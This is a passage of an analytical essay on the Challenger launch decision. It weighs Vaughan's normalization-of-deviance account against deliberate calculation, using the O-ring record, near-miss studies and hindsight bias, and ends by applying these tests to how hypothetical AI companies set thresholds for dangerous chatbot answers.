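Vaughan distinguishes three demands within the wider culture, which she calls the culture of production. NASA inherited a demand for technical rigour from the Apollo moon program. Its bargain with Congress added a demand to control costs and keep to a schedule. As contractors took over more of the work, the agency needed more rules to coordinate them, and following procedure became a third demand.

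Each demand made it easier to continue flying. Rigour at NASA meant that a launch recommendation needed numbers behind it. The group had numbers in favour of flying, such as the 0.090 and 0.095 inches, whereas a doubt about the joint was often only an engineer's hunch. The schedule discouraged the long interruption needed to find out why the joint behaved as it did. Because people had followed every procedure, they felt they had done all they could to make the flight safe.

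Vaughan writes that production pressure worked at a "prerational level," meaning that it influenced people before they consciously chose anything. In her account, the schedule had already determined which proposals seemed reasonable, so a manager never weighed safety against it by thinking "this joint may fail, but we cannot miss the March launch." Nobody had to tell the engineers that the schedule mattered. Even in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the danger of O-ring erosion, one of their recommendations was to use a motor test to approve a second supplier of putty, "to protect the flight program schedule."

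An influence of this kind is difficult to prove because it leaves little trace. Vaughan offers some indirect evidence in *System Effects*. NASA halted flights for problems it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, which suggests that managers would sacrifice the schedule when they believed the shuttle was in danger. But they may also have expected some repairs to take less time than others. Thiokol's supervisor of structural design thought some of the permanent solutions for the joint would take several years.

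In Vaughan's account of the "normalization of deviance" at NASA, the deviation was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. The people involved were conforming to what their workplace demanded of them. Writers often use the term to mean the opposite, that people grew careless or got used to breaking rules. Columbia Magazine, for instance, describes the deviations at NASA as departures from safety protocols.

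Suppose a factory must stop a machine when a bearing reaches 80°C. Each time a bearing overheats, engineers study it, find a plausible reason, and formally raise the limit, first to 85°C and then to 90°C. The machine now runs every day at a temperature its designers would have called a failure. An inspector looking only for violations would find none, because everyone followed the procedure for changing the limit instead of ignoring it.

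### What the reviewers could see

Before every launch, NASA held a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review, at which people from outside the work group tried to find flaws in its analysis. The review began with Thiokol, went through several boards at Marshall, then passed to officials at Johnson and finally to headquarters, usually about ten days before launch. The questioning was aggressive. But the shuttle had some 60 million parts, and the reviewers could not repeat the engineering on each one, so they could challenge only what the work group showed them.

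Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour, hierarchy and specialist language hide a problem without anyone intending to hide it. Summaries are one way this happens. In February 1985 Thiokol and Mulloy gave one of the Marshall boards an 18-page analysis of the cold-weather damage, listing temperature as a concern. At the headquarters review nine days later, the analysis took up only a chart or two, which did not mention temperature.

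Safety reviewers inside and outside NASA were also unlikely to hear about a problem unless the engineers had already classified it as serious. NASA's internal safety offices depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited infrequently.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and was mistaken only about the risk. This is hard to reconcile with what senior people told the Rogers Commission. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring seal "the secret seal." Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup.

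Headquarters got the full history of O-ring erosion once, at a briefing on 19 August 1985. Thiokol and Marshall listed every earlier case and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical." They also advised that it was safe to keep flying as long as the joints were clean, fitted tightly and passed the 200-pound leak check. The Commission thought the history alone was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters did not order one, and the next shuttle flew eight days later. Structural secrecy cannot explain that decision, since the briefing gave headquarters the facts. Officials there also had the work group's assurance that the shuttle was safe.

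## The night before the launch and the dispute over Vaughan's reading

Until January 1986, the engineers who worried about the O-rings still recommended flying. On the evening of 27 January they recommended against it, with the support of Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, but the shuttle flew the next morning. That makes the last night the hardest part for Vaughan to explain, and her critics concentrate on it.

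### A question about the cold

Lawrence Wear, the NASA manager who ran the booster motor project at Marshall, was the first to ask about the cold. At about one in the afternoon, according to the Rogers Commission's chronology, he asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company had any concerns about the forecast. Robert Ebeling soon gathered Thiokol's engineers in Utah. He recalled that they were adamant about their concerns, because the forecast was far below anything in their data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, obtained a forecast of 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38. He asked that Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, take part in the decision, because he wanted engineers rather than program managers to make it.

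In the first call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as advice to delay. He urged his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to bring in Marshall's director and to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Johnson. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising "questions and issues" and decided not to tell Aldrich.

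The amoral calculator explanation is that Reinartz was keeping bad news from someone who might stop the launch, while Vaughan's is that he was treating an unfinished technical discussion as a matter for his own level of the hierarchy. Wear's question suggests that Marshall's managers were not trying to avoid the subject of cold, but it does not show what Reinartz was thinking.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. It had 34 participants: 14 at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and 5 at Kennedy in Florida. They had no video link.

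### The charts and NASA's challenge

Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. Vaughan describes how they divided up the charts and faxed them without first checking them as a set. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* adds that they relied on data they had used before to support launches. Roger Boisjoly argued against the launch with a main chart copied word for word from an earlier presentation in Washington, which had explained why the shuttle could keep flying.

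Boisjoly argued that cold could delay the sealing of the joint. It would harden the O-rings and thicken the grease, so the primary ring might take longer to seal. He compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack." The delay mattered because the secondary ring was a reliable backup only briefly. Thiokol thought it would probably seal if the primary failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition. After that the chances fell because the joint was opening, and beyond 330 milliseconds they were slight. If the primary sealed late and then failed, the secondary might no longer be able to take over.

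Boisjoly's best evidence was the flight of January 1985, when gas had got past two primary rings at 53°F. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past primary rings in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was blacker and covered a wider arc. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not.

Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

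Mulloy argued that the data did not justify a new limit. In two laboratory tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed quickly enough, although the tests had not used an actual booster joint. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch. He said such a limit might keep NASA from launching until April.

The remark about April is good evidence that Mulloy was thinking about the schedule, as the amoral calculator explanation requires. He later told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that he had been questioning whether the limit made sense. Vaughan agrees that the schedule mattered. In her account, NASA's managers were surprised that anyone would stop a launch because of a flawed analysis, and they made their usual challenges more harshly than normal. They had also found errors in the charts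 that contradicted Thiokol's argument.

Mulloy had reason to object to the 53°F limit, because Thiokol had taken it from the coldest previous flight and had not shown that anything changed in the joint below that temperature. McDonald could see why NASA objected to 53°F, but not how it could accept anything below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. Mulloy replied that 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then about 55°F.

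McDonald called this "asinine." He argued that propellant insulates so well that even several hours at 100 degrees below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. Mulloy later acknowledged that the coldest test he knew of for the putty and O-rings together was a motor firing at 40°F, 14 degrees warmer than the forecast. NASA's managers had looked much harder for weaknesses in the case against launching than in the case for it.

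### Thirty minutes on mute

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's private discussion lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said the managers would have to decide. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who supervised work on the motor cases, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they realized they were not persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice-president, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers.

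The managers gave two main reasons for launching. Tests had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, which they described as three times the previous worst erosion. They also said that if the primary ring failed, the secondary would be in position to seal. The first reason addressed erosion, but Boisjoly was worried that a cold ring would move too slowly. The margin also depended on the comparison, since 0.125 inches was about 3.3 times the erosion of January 1985 but only 2.4 times the deepest erosion in a field joint, in 1981. The ring in the nozzle joint that failed in April 1985 had lost more than 0.125 inches.

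Lund told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that a motor was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not prove this, and nobody else could have. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held the next day, so any proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

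Much the same thing happened the next morning with different people. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch tower. Rockwell's executives meant this as advice against launching, but NASA's managers did not take it that way. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also criticized NASA for appearing to demand proof that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident. Aldrich knew nothing of the O-ring dispute, so a scheme by Mulloy to intimidate Thiokol cannot explain both episodes. A widely shared expectation that launches would go ahead could explain both, and so could schedule pressure that each manager consciously gave in to.

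The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his theory that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, objected that Vaughan uses culture to explain what was an exercise of power. In his view, the engineers recognized the danger and said so, but their superiors overruled them. Silbey (2009) lists both Perrow and Vaughan among the sociologists sceptical of "safety culture" as an explanation of disasters, but they disagree about what happened at Thiokol that night. The caucus is strong evidence for Perrow. About ten engineers were in the room, and Boisjoly testified that none of them had spoken in favour of launching. Even a Columbia Magazine article sympathetic to Vaughan says that Thiokol's managers "overruled their engineers."

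The managers also had a motive. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, and Aerossurance notes that some people later suspected Thiokol's executives were worried about a bid for new work. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Lund said Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

Vaughan holds that leaders in Congress, the administration and NASA "set up the tragedy" through political bargains that put pressure on the shuttle program, though she finds no evidence that they intended harm. This answers a complaint that she excuses the powerful, but it explains little about the four executives. Perrow is right that authority determined whose judgement prevailed, but this doesn't show whether the executives were knowingly gambling with the crew's lives or thought the engineers had failed to make their case.

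### What the other sites heard

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out Thiokol's new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan points out that people at Marshall and Kennedy did not know Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers were also unaware that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be called off. When she sent the participants a draft of her book years later, some were shocked to learn what had happened at the other sites. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever brought them all together to compare their accounts.

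Boisjoly said he had "left the room feeling badly defeated," but also that management had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Vaughan found that other people who could have helped stayed silent because they deferred to authority or had not worked on the boosters recently. She says that all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected further damage rather than a catastrophe, and that the one who feared a catastrophe said nothing during the teleconference. This is a little surprising because Boisjoly had warned six months earlier that a joint failure could cost lives, though he could have feared a disaster without expecting it the next morning.

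William Rogers told one witness that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch "almost to a man." Vaughan objects that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, and that the only ones the Commission called to testify were the seven who opposed the launch. Her objection fairly corrects the picture of united engineers facing reckless managers, but Thiokol's managers still overruled the people who knew most about the seals.

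NASA still heard some objections while Thiokol was on mute, because McDonald was sitting with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. Just before the caucus, he had urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Hardy took the remark as support for launching, but McDonald argued for a delay while Thiokol was off the line and again after the teleconference. He gave three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, the ice, and seas so rough that the booster recovery ships were heading for shore. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his worries in an advisory capacity.

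At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich and discussed the recovery ships. Mulloy warned that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas later said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were against launching.

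The omission of the O-ring dispute from the call to Aldrich is the most damaging evidence against Vaughan's account of that night. Mulloy maintained that the question belonged at his own level, that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that launching broke no formal criterion. Leaving it out was routine if he believed this, but concealment if he feared that Aldrich would stop the launch. In his favour, he and Reinartz did tell Lucas about the dispute, though not how serious it had been, and showed him Thiokol's written recommendation. But General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, objected that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

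NASA did not tell the Commission about the teleconference. The Online Ethics Center credits McDonald with alerting the Commission to it. According to Aerossurance, McDonald's memoir says some people at NASA and Thiokol were untruthful after the disaster. Their untruthfulness shows that they feared blame, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed before the launch.

### The chart that nobody drew

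During the teleconference, participants discussed the temperatures of flights that had returned with damaged O-rings. The field joints, the type that failed on *Challenger*, had shown damage at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures show no obvious pattern until one adds the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

Two investigators working for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, made the full comparison after the disaster. The Rogers Commission reported damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty lost its boosters at sea, so the true figure is three of nineteen. The Commission's flight-by-flight record also allows some further comparisons, counting erosion, escaping gas and heat damage:

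| Flights and joints compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All recovered flights, field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Flights since February 1984, field joints | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| All recovered flights, field and nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

The first row would be an unlikely coincidence. Seven of the 23 recovered flights had field-joint damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among those seven is

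(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. The second row includes only flights after NASA raised the pressure of its leak check, which had itself made erosion more common. The same calculation gives about 1 in 90, so the change in pressure does not explain the pattern.

When the nozzle joints are included, however, the chance rises to about 1 in 9, because those joints were often damaged in warm weather too. An engineer who looked at all the damage together could have missed the effect of cold. Choosing the right joints and the right dividing line is also easier after an accident. Vaughan writes that the comparison "conclusively proved the correlation," but four cold flights are too few to support that claim. The comparison was still easily enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, since *Challenger*'s O-rings would be more than 20 degrees colder than any that had flown.

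Aerossurance cites the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that NASA would probably have decided differently if Thiokol had presented the complete record. It also cautions that nobody may have collected all the data in one place by that night. Vaughan thinks the engineers had the data but fell back on their usual routines in an unfamiliar situation with little time.

Deliberate calculation is a poor explanation for the missing chart. Managers who wanted to launch had no reason to draw it, but Boisjoly and Thompson badly wanted this kind of evidence and didn't draw it either.

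### Who wrote the rules?

The charge that managers broke NASA's rules rests largely on a launch constraint, a formal status for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985, after inspectors found the nozzle joint whose primary ring had never sealed. He waived it for each of the next six flights. The Rogers Commission concluded that this appeared to have been "at the expense of flight safety."

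Vaughan watched recordings of the hearings and noticed that the Commission's members used "waive" to mean "ignore." She explains that at NASA, a launch constraint ensured that a problem got an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. Mulloy had therefore followed an approved procedure.

The written definition of a launch constraint was stricter than the test Mulloy described. A 1980 letter from Marshall, quoted by the Rogers Commission, required a constraint to remain until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy testified that he had checked whether new damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held.

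Whether he met the stricter test depends on what "the problem" was. It could have been that a nozzle joint's primary O-ring failed to seal and exposed the secondary ring to erosion. In that case, he had reason to expect that the stronger leak check would prevent a repeat, and no secondary ring eroded on the next six flights. But if the problem was O-ring erosion in general, it recurred on four of those six flights.

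NASA's system for reporting problems also required Marshall to tell Aldrich's level about launch constraints, but the Commission found that Aldrich knew about neither this constraint nor the waivers. The missing report is harder to explain away, because having an approved procedure for waivers did not excuse Marshall from reporting the constraint.

Even the waiver procedure seems to have failed for *Challenger*'s final flight. In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had long been open. Thiokol's Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although he was on the task force still trying to fix it. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." McDonald sent NASA the formal request to close the problem on 10 December, seven weeks before he argued against the launch.

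Marshall's tracking system then recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error. He testified that, as a result, the constraint had not come up as an open item in the review for *Challenger*, and that the Commission would find no project signature. By his account, then, this flight lacked the signed document Vaughan describes.

Vaughan's claim that "no rules were violated" is therefore too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Marshall's managers generally followed the center's procedures as they understood them. Even that compliance is limited evidence of good faith, because Marshall controlled so many of the rules. Mulloy imposed the constraint, judged whether each flight satisfied it, and waived it. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, so a launch in freezing weather could not violate one, and Mulloy used the absence of a limit as an argument against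 Thiokol.

In 1992 the criminologist Ronald Kramer called the disaster a state-corporate crime, meaning an illegal or socially injurious act that results when a government body and a company pursue a common goal. This definition does not require a broken rule, so Vaughan's discoveries about NASA's procedures do not refute Kramer. But it can also cover an honest mistake, so applying the label does not show whether anyone knowingly took the risk. Vaughan blames political bargains and the growing use of contractors, so she and Kramer may disagree less about the causes than the word "crime" suggests.

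### Whether the earlier history still stands

Boisjoly, who had spent years helping Vaughan understand the technology, raised another objection when he read her draft, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan reports that none of the other participants who read it disputed her interpretation. She concluded that everyone on the teleconference had conformed to the culture of production.

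Boisjoly was right to object. He and Thompson had asked their managers to act on the evidence of soot and their own experience, without the numbers expected in NASA's culture. Vaughan's account explains why managers gave this evidence so little weight. It does not explain as well why four executives excluded the engineers from the decision, or why Mulloy and Reinartz told Aldrich about the parachutes but not the O-rings.

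Vaughan's account of the earlier years does not depend on these points. It rests mainly on documents from before the disaster, while much of the evidence about the last night comes from people defending themselves afterwards. Even if Mulloy concealed the dispute in January 1986, that would not show he had been concealing the danger all along. The engineers had joined in the earlier approvals, and McDonald had asked NASA to close the O-ring problem only weeks before. Vaughan also notes that the booster engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had once caused a two-month delay, so they could stop a flight when they convinced others that something was wrong.

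The amoral calculator reading itself depends on something like the earlier history. Launching on time would save NASA a delay of hours, or perhaps weeks if Thiokol insisted on its limit. A failure could kill the crew, destroy an irreplaceable spacecraft and end the managers' careers. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would accept that risk only if he thought failure was very unlikely. Four years of damaged O-rings and safe landings had given him reason to think so.

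## What evidence separates normalization from calculation

Years of damaged O-rings and safe landings may have reassured NASA's managers, but one accident cannot show that narrow escapes reassure people in general. Researchers can test this part of Vaughan's account experimentally by giving two groups the same facts about a danger and telling only one group about earlier escapes.

### Near misses that people count as successes

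A near miss is an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that organizations learn little from near misses because they treat them as successes. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

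Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, they gave all participants data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the risk felt lower to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Similarly, someone who has often driven home tired may still know how much tiredness raises the chance of a crash but no longer feel afraid.

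This result is hard to explain with the amoral-calculator model, because a near miss should not change a calculator's choice if it changes neither the gain nor the expected penalty. But the participants were still choosing between options with different risks, so they may have been calculating badly rather than not calculating.

The ratings also give an amoral calculator a reason to take reckless risks. If an organization judges a near miss as a success, a manager who takes such a risk gets credit every time luck prevents a disaster. Judging managers only by results could therefore encourage both normalization and calculation.

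The experiments test only a small part of Vaughan's account. Participants learned about near misses from a few lines of text, whereas NASA's work group dealt with O-ring damage for years and produced calculations to justify each decision to fly. The finding that near misses reassure people makes her account more plausible, but it does not show that a whole organization will come to share a mistaken belief.

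Not every near miss reassures people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people who see a near miss as a disaster they avoided tend to take fewer precautions, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to protect themselves. She thinks near misses affect how dangerous an event seems, rather than how likely people think it is.

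The nozzle joint failure in April 1985 could mean either that the backup ring had worked or that the shuttle had been lucky. Mulloy's report to headquarters was closer to the first view, and Boisjoly's warning was closer to the second.

### How much 24 safe flights could prove

A run of safe flights justifies some reassurance, since a dangerous machine is less likely than a safe one to survive many flights. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. If each flight independently had the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁴.

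A common test rules out any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives the test is the solution of

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117. At 95% confidence, then, the record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11.7% per flight, or more than one disaster in every nine flights. This doesn't mean that the risk was that high, only that 24 successes were too few to rule it out.

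In an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The safe flights did almost nothing to settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% if the engineers were right and about 99.98% if the managers were. Someone who at first thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure afterward. NASA, which flew nine missions in 1985, would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support that figure at 95% confidence.

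A single disaster is far more informative than a successful flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and about 22% by the engineers'. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, about one in every 68 flights.

The calculation assumes that every flight carried the same risk, which was a poor assumption for a launch in freezing weather. One of the managers responsible for the boosters still made this assumption, saying that NASA would be taking "essentially the same risk on Jan. 28" as on every flight since it first saw erosion (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*).

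The calculation also counts a flight with a burned O-ring simply as a success. Feynman compared taking comfort from such flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little reassurance about the next.

A huge gap between two estimates does not show that anyone was lying. Feynman suggested that NASA's management might have been trying to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or might have sincerely believed its own figure, which would mean that managers and engineers were communicating incredibly badly. The first explanation is close to amoral calculation, and the second resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. To choose between them, one would need to know which figure managers used when they were not trying to persuade anyone.

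### Thirty-three studies of other industries

Sedlar and colleagues' review is the broadest survey of normalization outside NASA. In February 2021 they searched four databases for research on the normalization of deviance or risk and found 147 papers. They kept 33, which covered hospitals, oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, railways, firefighting and food processing. They excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttle.

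Most of the evidence is indirect. Of the 33 papers Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, 13 are conceptual articles that apply or develop the idea without a new study. Seven are case studies, seven analyse incidents, accidents or legal claims, and two review other literature. Only four rely mainly on interviews, observation or similar fieldwork. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess the papers' quality, because such tools do not suit conceptual articles and case studies. Instead, they treated a paper's presence in the databases they searched as a sign of academic quality.

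*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* cites this review as evidence that the same dynamics appear consistently in every sector examined, and infers that they are structural features of organizations that manage risk under competitive pressure. That inference is too strong, because the review searched for papers about normalization and excluded those that did not discuss it, so it was bound to find normalization in every industry it covered. The review shows that researchers in many industries find the idea useful, but it does not show how common normalization is or whether it explains accidents better than calculation does.

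The papers also differ from Vaughan in what they count as deviance. Most examples in the review involve workers departing from procedures, rather than hardware departing from its design. To free the operating room sooner, some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from anaesthesia. Some firefighters skip safety checks before entering a damaged building.

According to the review, people who deviate often seem largely unaware of it or feel justified. A nurse who has forgotten that a shortcut is forbidden fits the normalization account, but one who knows the rule and breaks it to save time may have weighed the risk to the patient, and may even think the patient benefits. Repetition can make both shortcuts look equally routine to an observer.

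Production pressure was one of the most common themes, appearing in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but it is consistent with both normalization and calculation. Risk normalization, meaning that people become less sensitive to a danger, better distinguishes the two. It appeared in only 16 of the 33 papers, including 3 of the 14 on healthcare.

The interviews and observations are more useful here because researchers can learn about habits that have not yet caused a disaster. In one study of 28 participants, experienced pilots said they had got used to the risks of flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. On some Australian rail journeys, drivers routinely passed one cautionary signal after another without reaching a clear one. The pilots' experience sounds like normalization, though pilots can also get better at flying in bad weather and reasonably accept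 more of it.

Sedlar and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues that counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions. Reports declined in the years before both shuttle disasters, and the researchers thought NASA had come to accept the anomalies rather than fix them. For example, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions before *Columbia* was lost, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before the accident. Reports could also have declined because engineers had repaired other faults, or because people had learned not to report them. The count alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but NASA's handling of the foam suggests that acceptance was at least part of the cause.

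### The disasters that researchers choose

Most famous cases of normalization were investigated because they ended in disaster. Commissions and sociologists rarely study organizations that loosened a standard and suffered no harm, so nobody knows how often normalization ends badly.

Studying only failed projects can make a common practice look like a cause of failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 engineering projects end in disaster, and investigators find that managers had gradually relaxed a safety limit in 18 of those 20. If managers had also relaxed a limit in 882 of the 980 projects that ended safely, then the failure rate was 2% both for projects with a relaxed limit (18 of 900) and for the others (2 of 100).

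Suppose instead that managers had relaxed a limit in only 182 of the safe projects. The failure rate would be 9% among projects with a relaxed limit and 0.25% among the rest, a 36-fold difference. The 20 disasters are the same in both versions, so studying them more thoroughly would not reveal which is true.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* accepts part of this point. It uses *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 because their records are exhaustive, and it says these cases show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. They are also weak evidence for its broader argument that AI companies are structurally predisposed to drift toward failure, because supporting that argument requires some idea of how many similar organizations did not fail.

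Hindsight creates a further problem. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation went ahead and succeeded, others that it went ahead and failed. They rated the decision on a scale from "clearly correct" to "incorrect and inexcusable." The outcome affected their ratings, though no one could have known it when making the decision.

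The same bias helps to explain why a near miss can look like good management. After a disaster, it can make an ordinary judgement look reckless or like a step in a long decline. Engineers make exceptions all the time, and after an accident investigators pick out the ones that concern the failed part. Vaughan reduced this problem by reading NASA's documents in chronological order, but she already knew that the O-rings had failed, and no one in 1981 had that reason to study them.

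In *The Sociology of Near Misses*, Gray (2018) recommends studying everyday close calls instead of starting from disasters. For AI, a researcher could choose a sample of releases before knowing how they turned out, so that the sample could include ones that caused no trouble. The hard part would be getting access to the companies' internal discussions.

### Five questions about a decision

Normalization and calculation make different predictions about what people believed and did before the outcome was known:

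| Question | If the danger had become normal | If managers were amoral calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Did decision-makers expect serious harm? | No, they thought the danger was small or under control | Yes, or they saw a substantial chance of it |
| Did they think they were breaking a standard? | No, they thought they were meeting it | Yes, if a standard forbade what they did |
| Did they weigh gain against harm? | Not consciously, because pressure had already shaped what seemed reasonable | Yes, and they counted harm only as a cost to themselves or the organization |
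| Did the limit of the acceptable move after each incident? | Yes, it expanded to include what had just happened | Not necessarily, since their choice depended on gains and penalties |
| Was information withheld on purpose or lost in the structure? | Lost, through summaries, specialization and hierarchy | Withheld, when it might have led someone to stop or punish them |

The most important question is whether the managers expected serious harm. If they did not, they could not have knowingly accepted it, however greedy they were. The best evidence is an estimate that someone wrote privately before the decision, because an official document may have been written to persuade a customer or regulator. If the only evidence is a warning in a manager's inbox, it would help to know whether the manager replied, asked for more tests or discussed the warning with anyone else.

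The question about standards is less decisive. The electrical executives whom Geis studied knew they were breaking the law, but an amoral calculator who writes the rules may not need to break them. Someone can also contribute to a violation without knowing it. Vaughan describes chains of decisions in which each employee acts legitimately but the combined result is illegal.

When evidence shows that managers weighed gain against harm, it matters whether they did so before or after deciding. Vaughan cites the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people sometimes come up with a rational justification only after they have made a decision. A comparison of costs and benefits may therefore be an excuse for a decision rather than its cause.

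Repeatedly relaxing a safety limit is the most distinctive sign of normalization, but an amoral calculator can fake it. Suppose a company keeps raising the rate of dangerous answers it will tolerate from a chatbot. If its staff's private estimates of the harm fall along with the official estimates, they have probably come to believe the product is safer. If they remain alarmed in private, the new limits are more likely to be a cover for knowingly accepting the danger. Engineers may also raise a limit because better tests have shown that the old one was too strict, so an investigator must also check whether the new evidence justified the change.

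Missing information is easiest to interpret by comparing it with what the same person did pass on. A summary that shortens every technical problem suggests structural secrecy, while one that includes minor problems but omits the problem most likely to stop the project suggests concealment. By this test, Mulloy and Reinartz's call to Aldrich looks more like concealment.

The answers can also differ between people in the same organization and from one year to the next, so a single verdict on "NASA" or "the company" would hide those differences.

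### When weighing harm becomes routine

In some cases the evidence is mixed because the organization has normalized the calculation itself. People know the product will cause some harm, and the company has a procedure for comparing that harm with the benefits. They have used the procedure so often that they no longer think of using it as a moral choice.

A hypothetical company allows the release of a chatbot if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its answers to medical questions are dangerous. Before the first release, a committee expects 5 million medical questions a month, which could mean up to 500 dangerous answers. Its members argue about this for days, consider the people the chatbot will help, and approve it. By the sixth release, users are asking 100 million medical questions a month. An employee records a rate of 0.9 in 10,000, sees it is below the limit, and approves the release. The chatbot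 now gives 9,000 dangerous answers a month, and nobody has considered whether that is acceptable.

The employee followed a standard and withheld nothing, and the limit never changed, but the expected harm had grown to 18 times the maximum the committee had accepted. The committee's original decision was a calculation, though not an amoral one, since its members cared about the users. The later approval was closer to what Vaughan describes in most organizations, where people follow rules more often than they compare costs and benefits.

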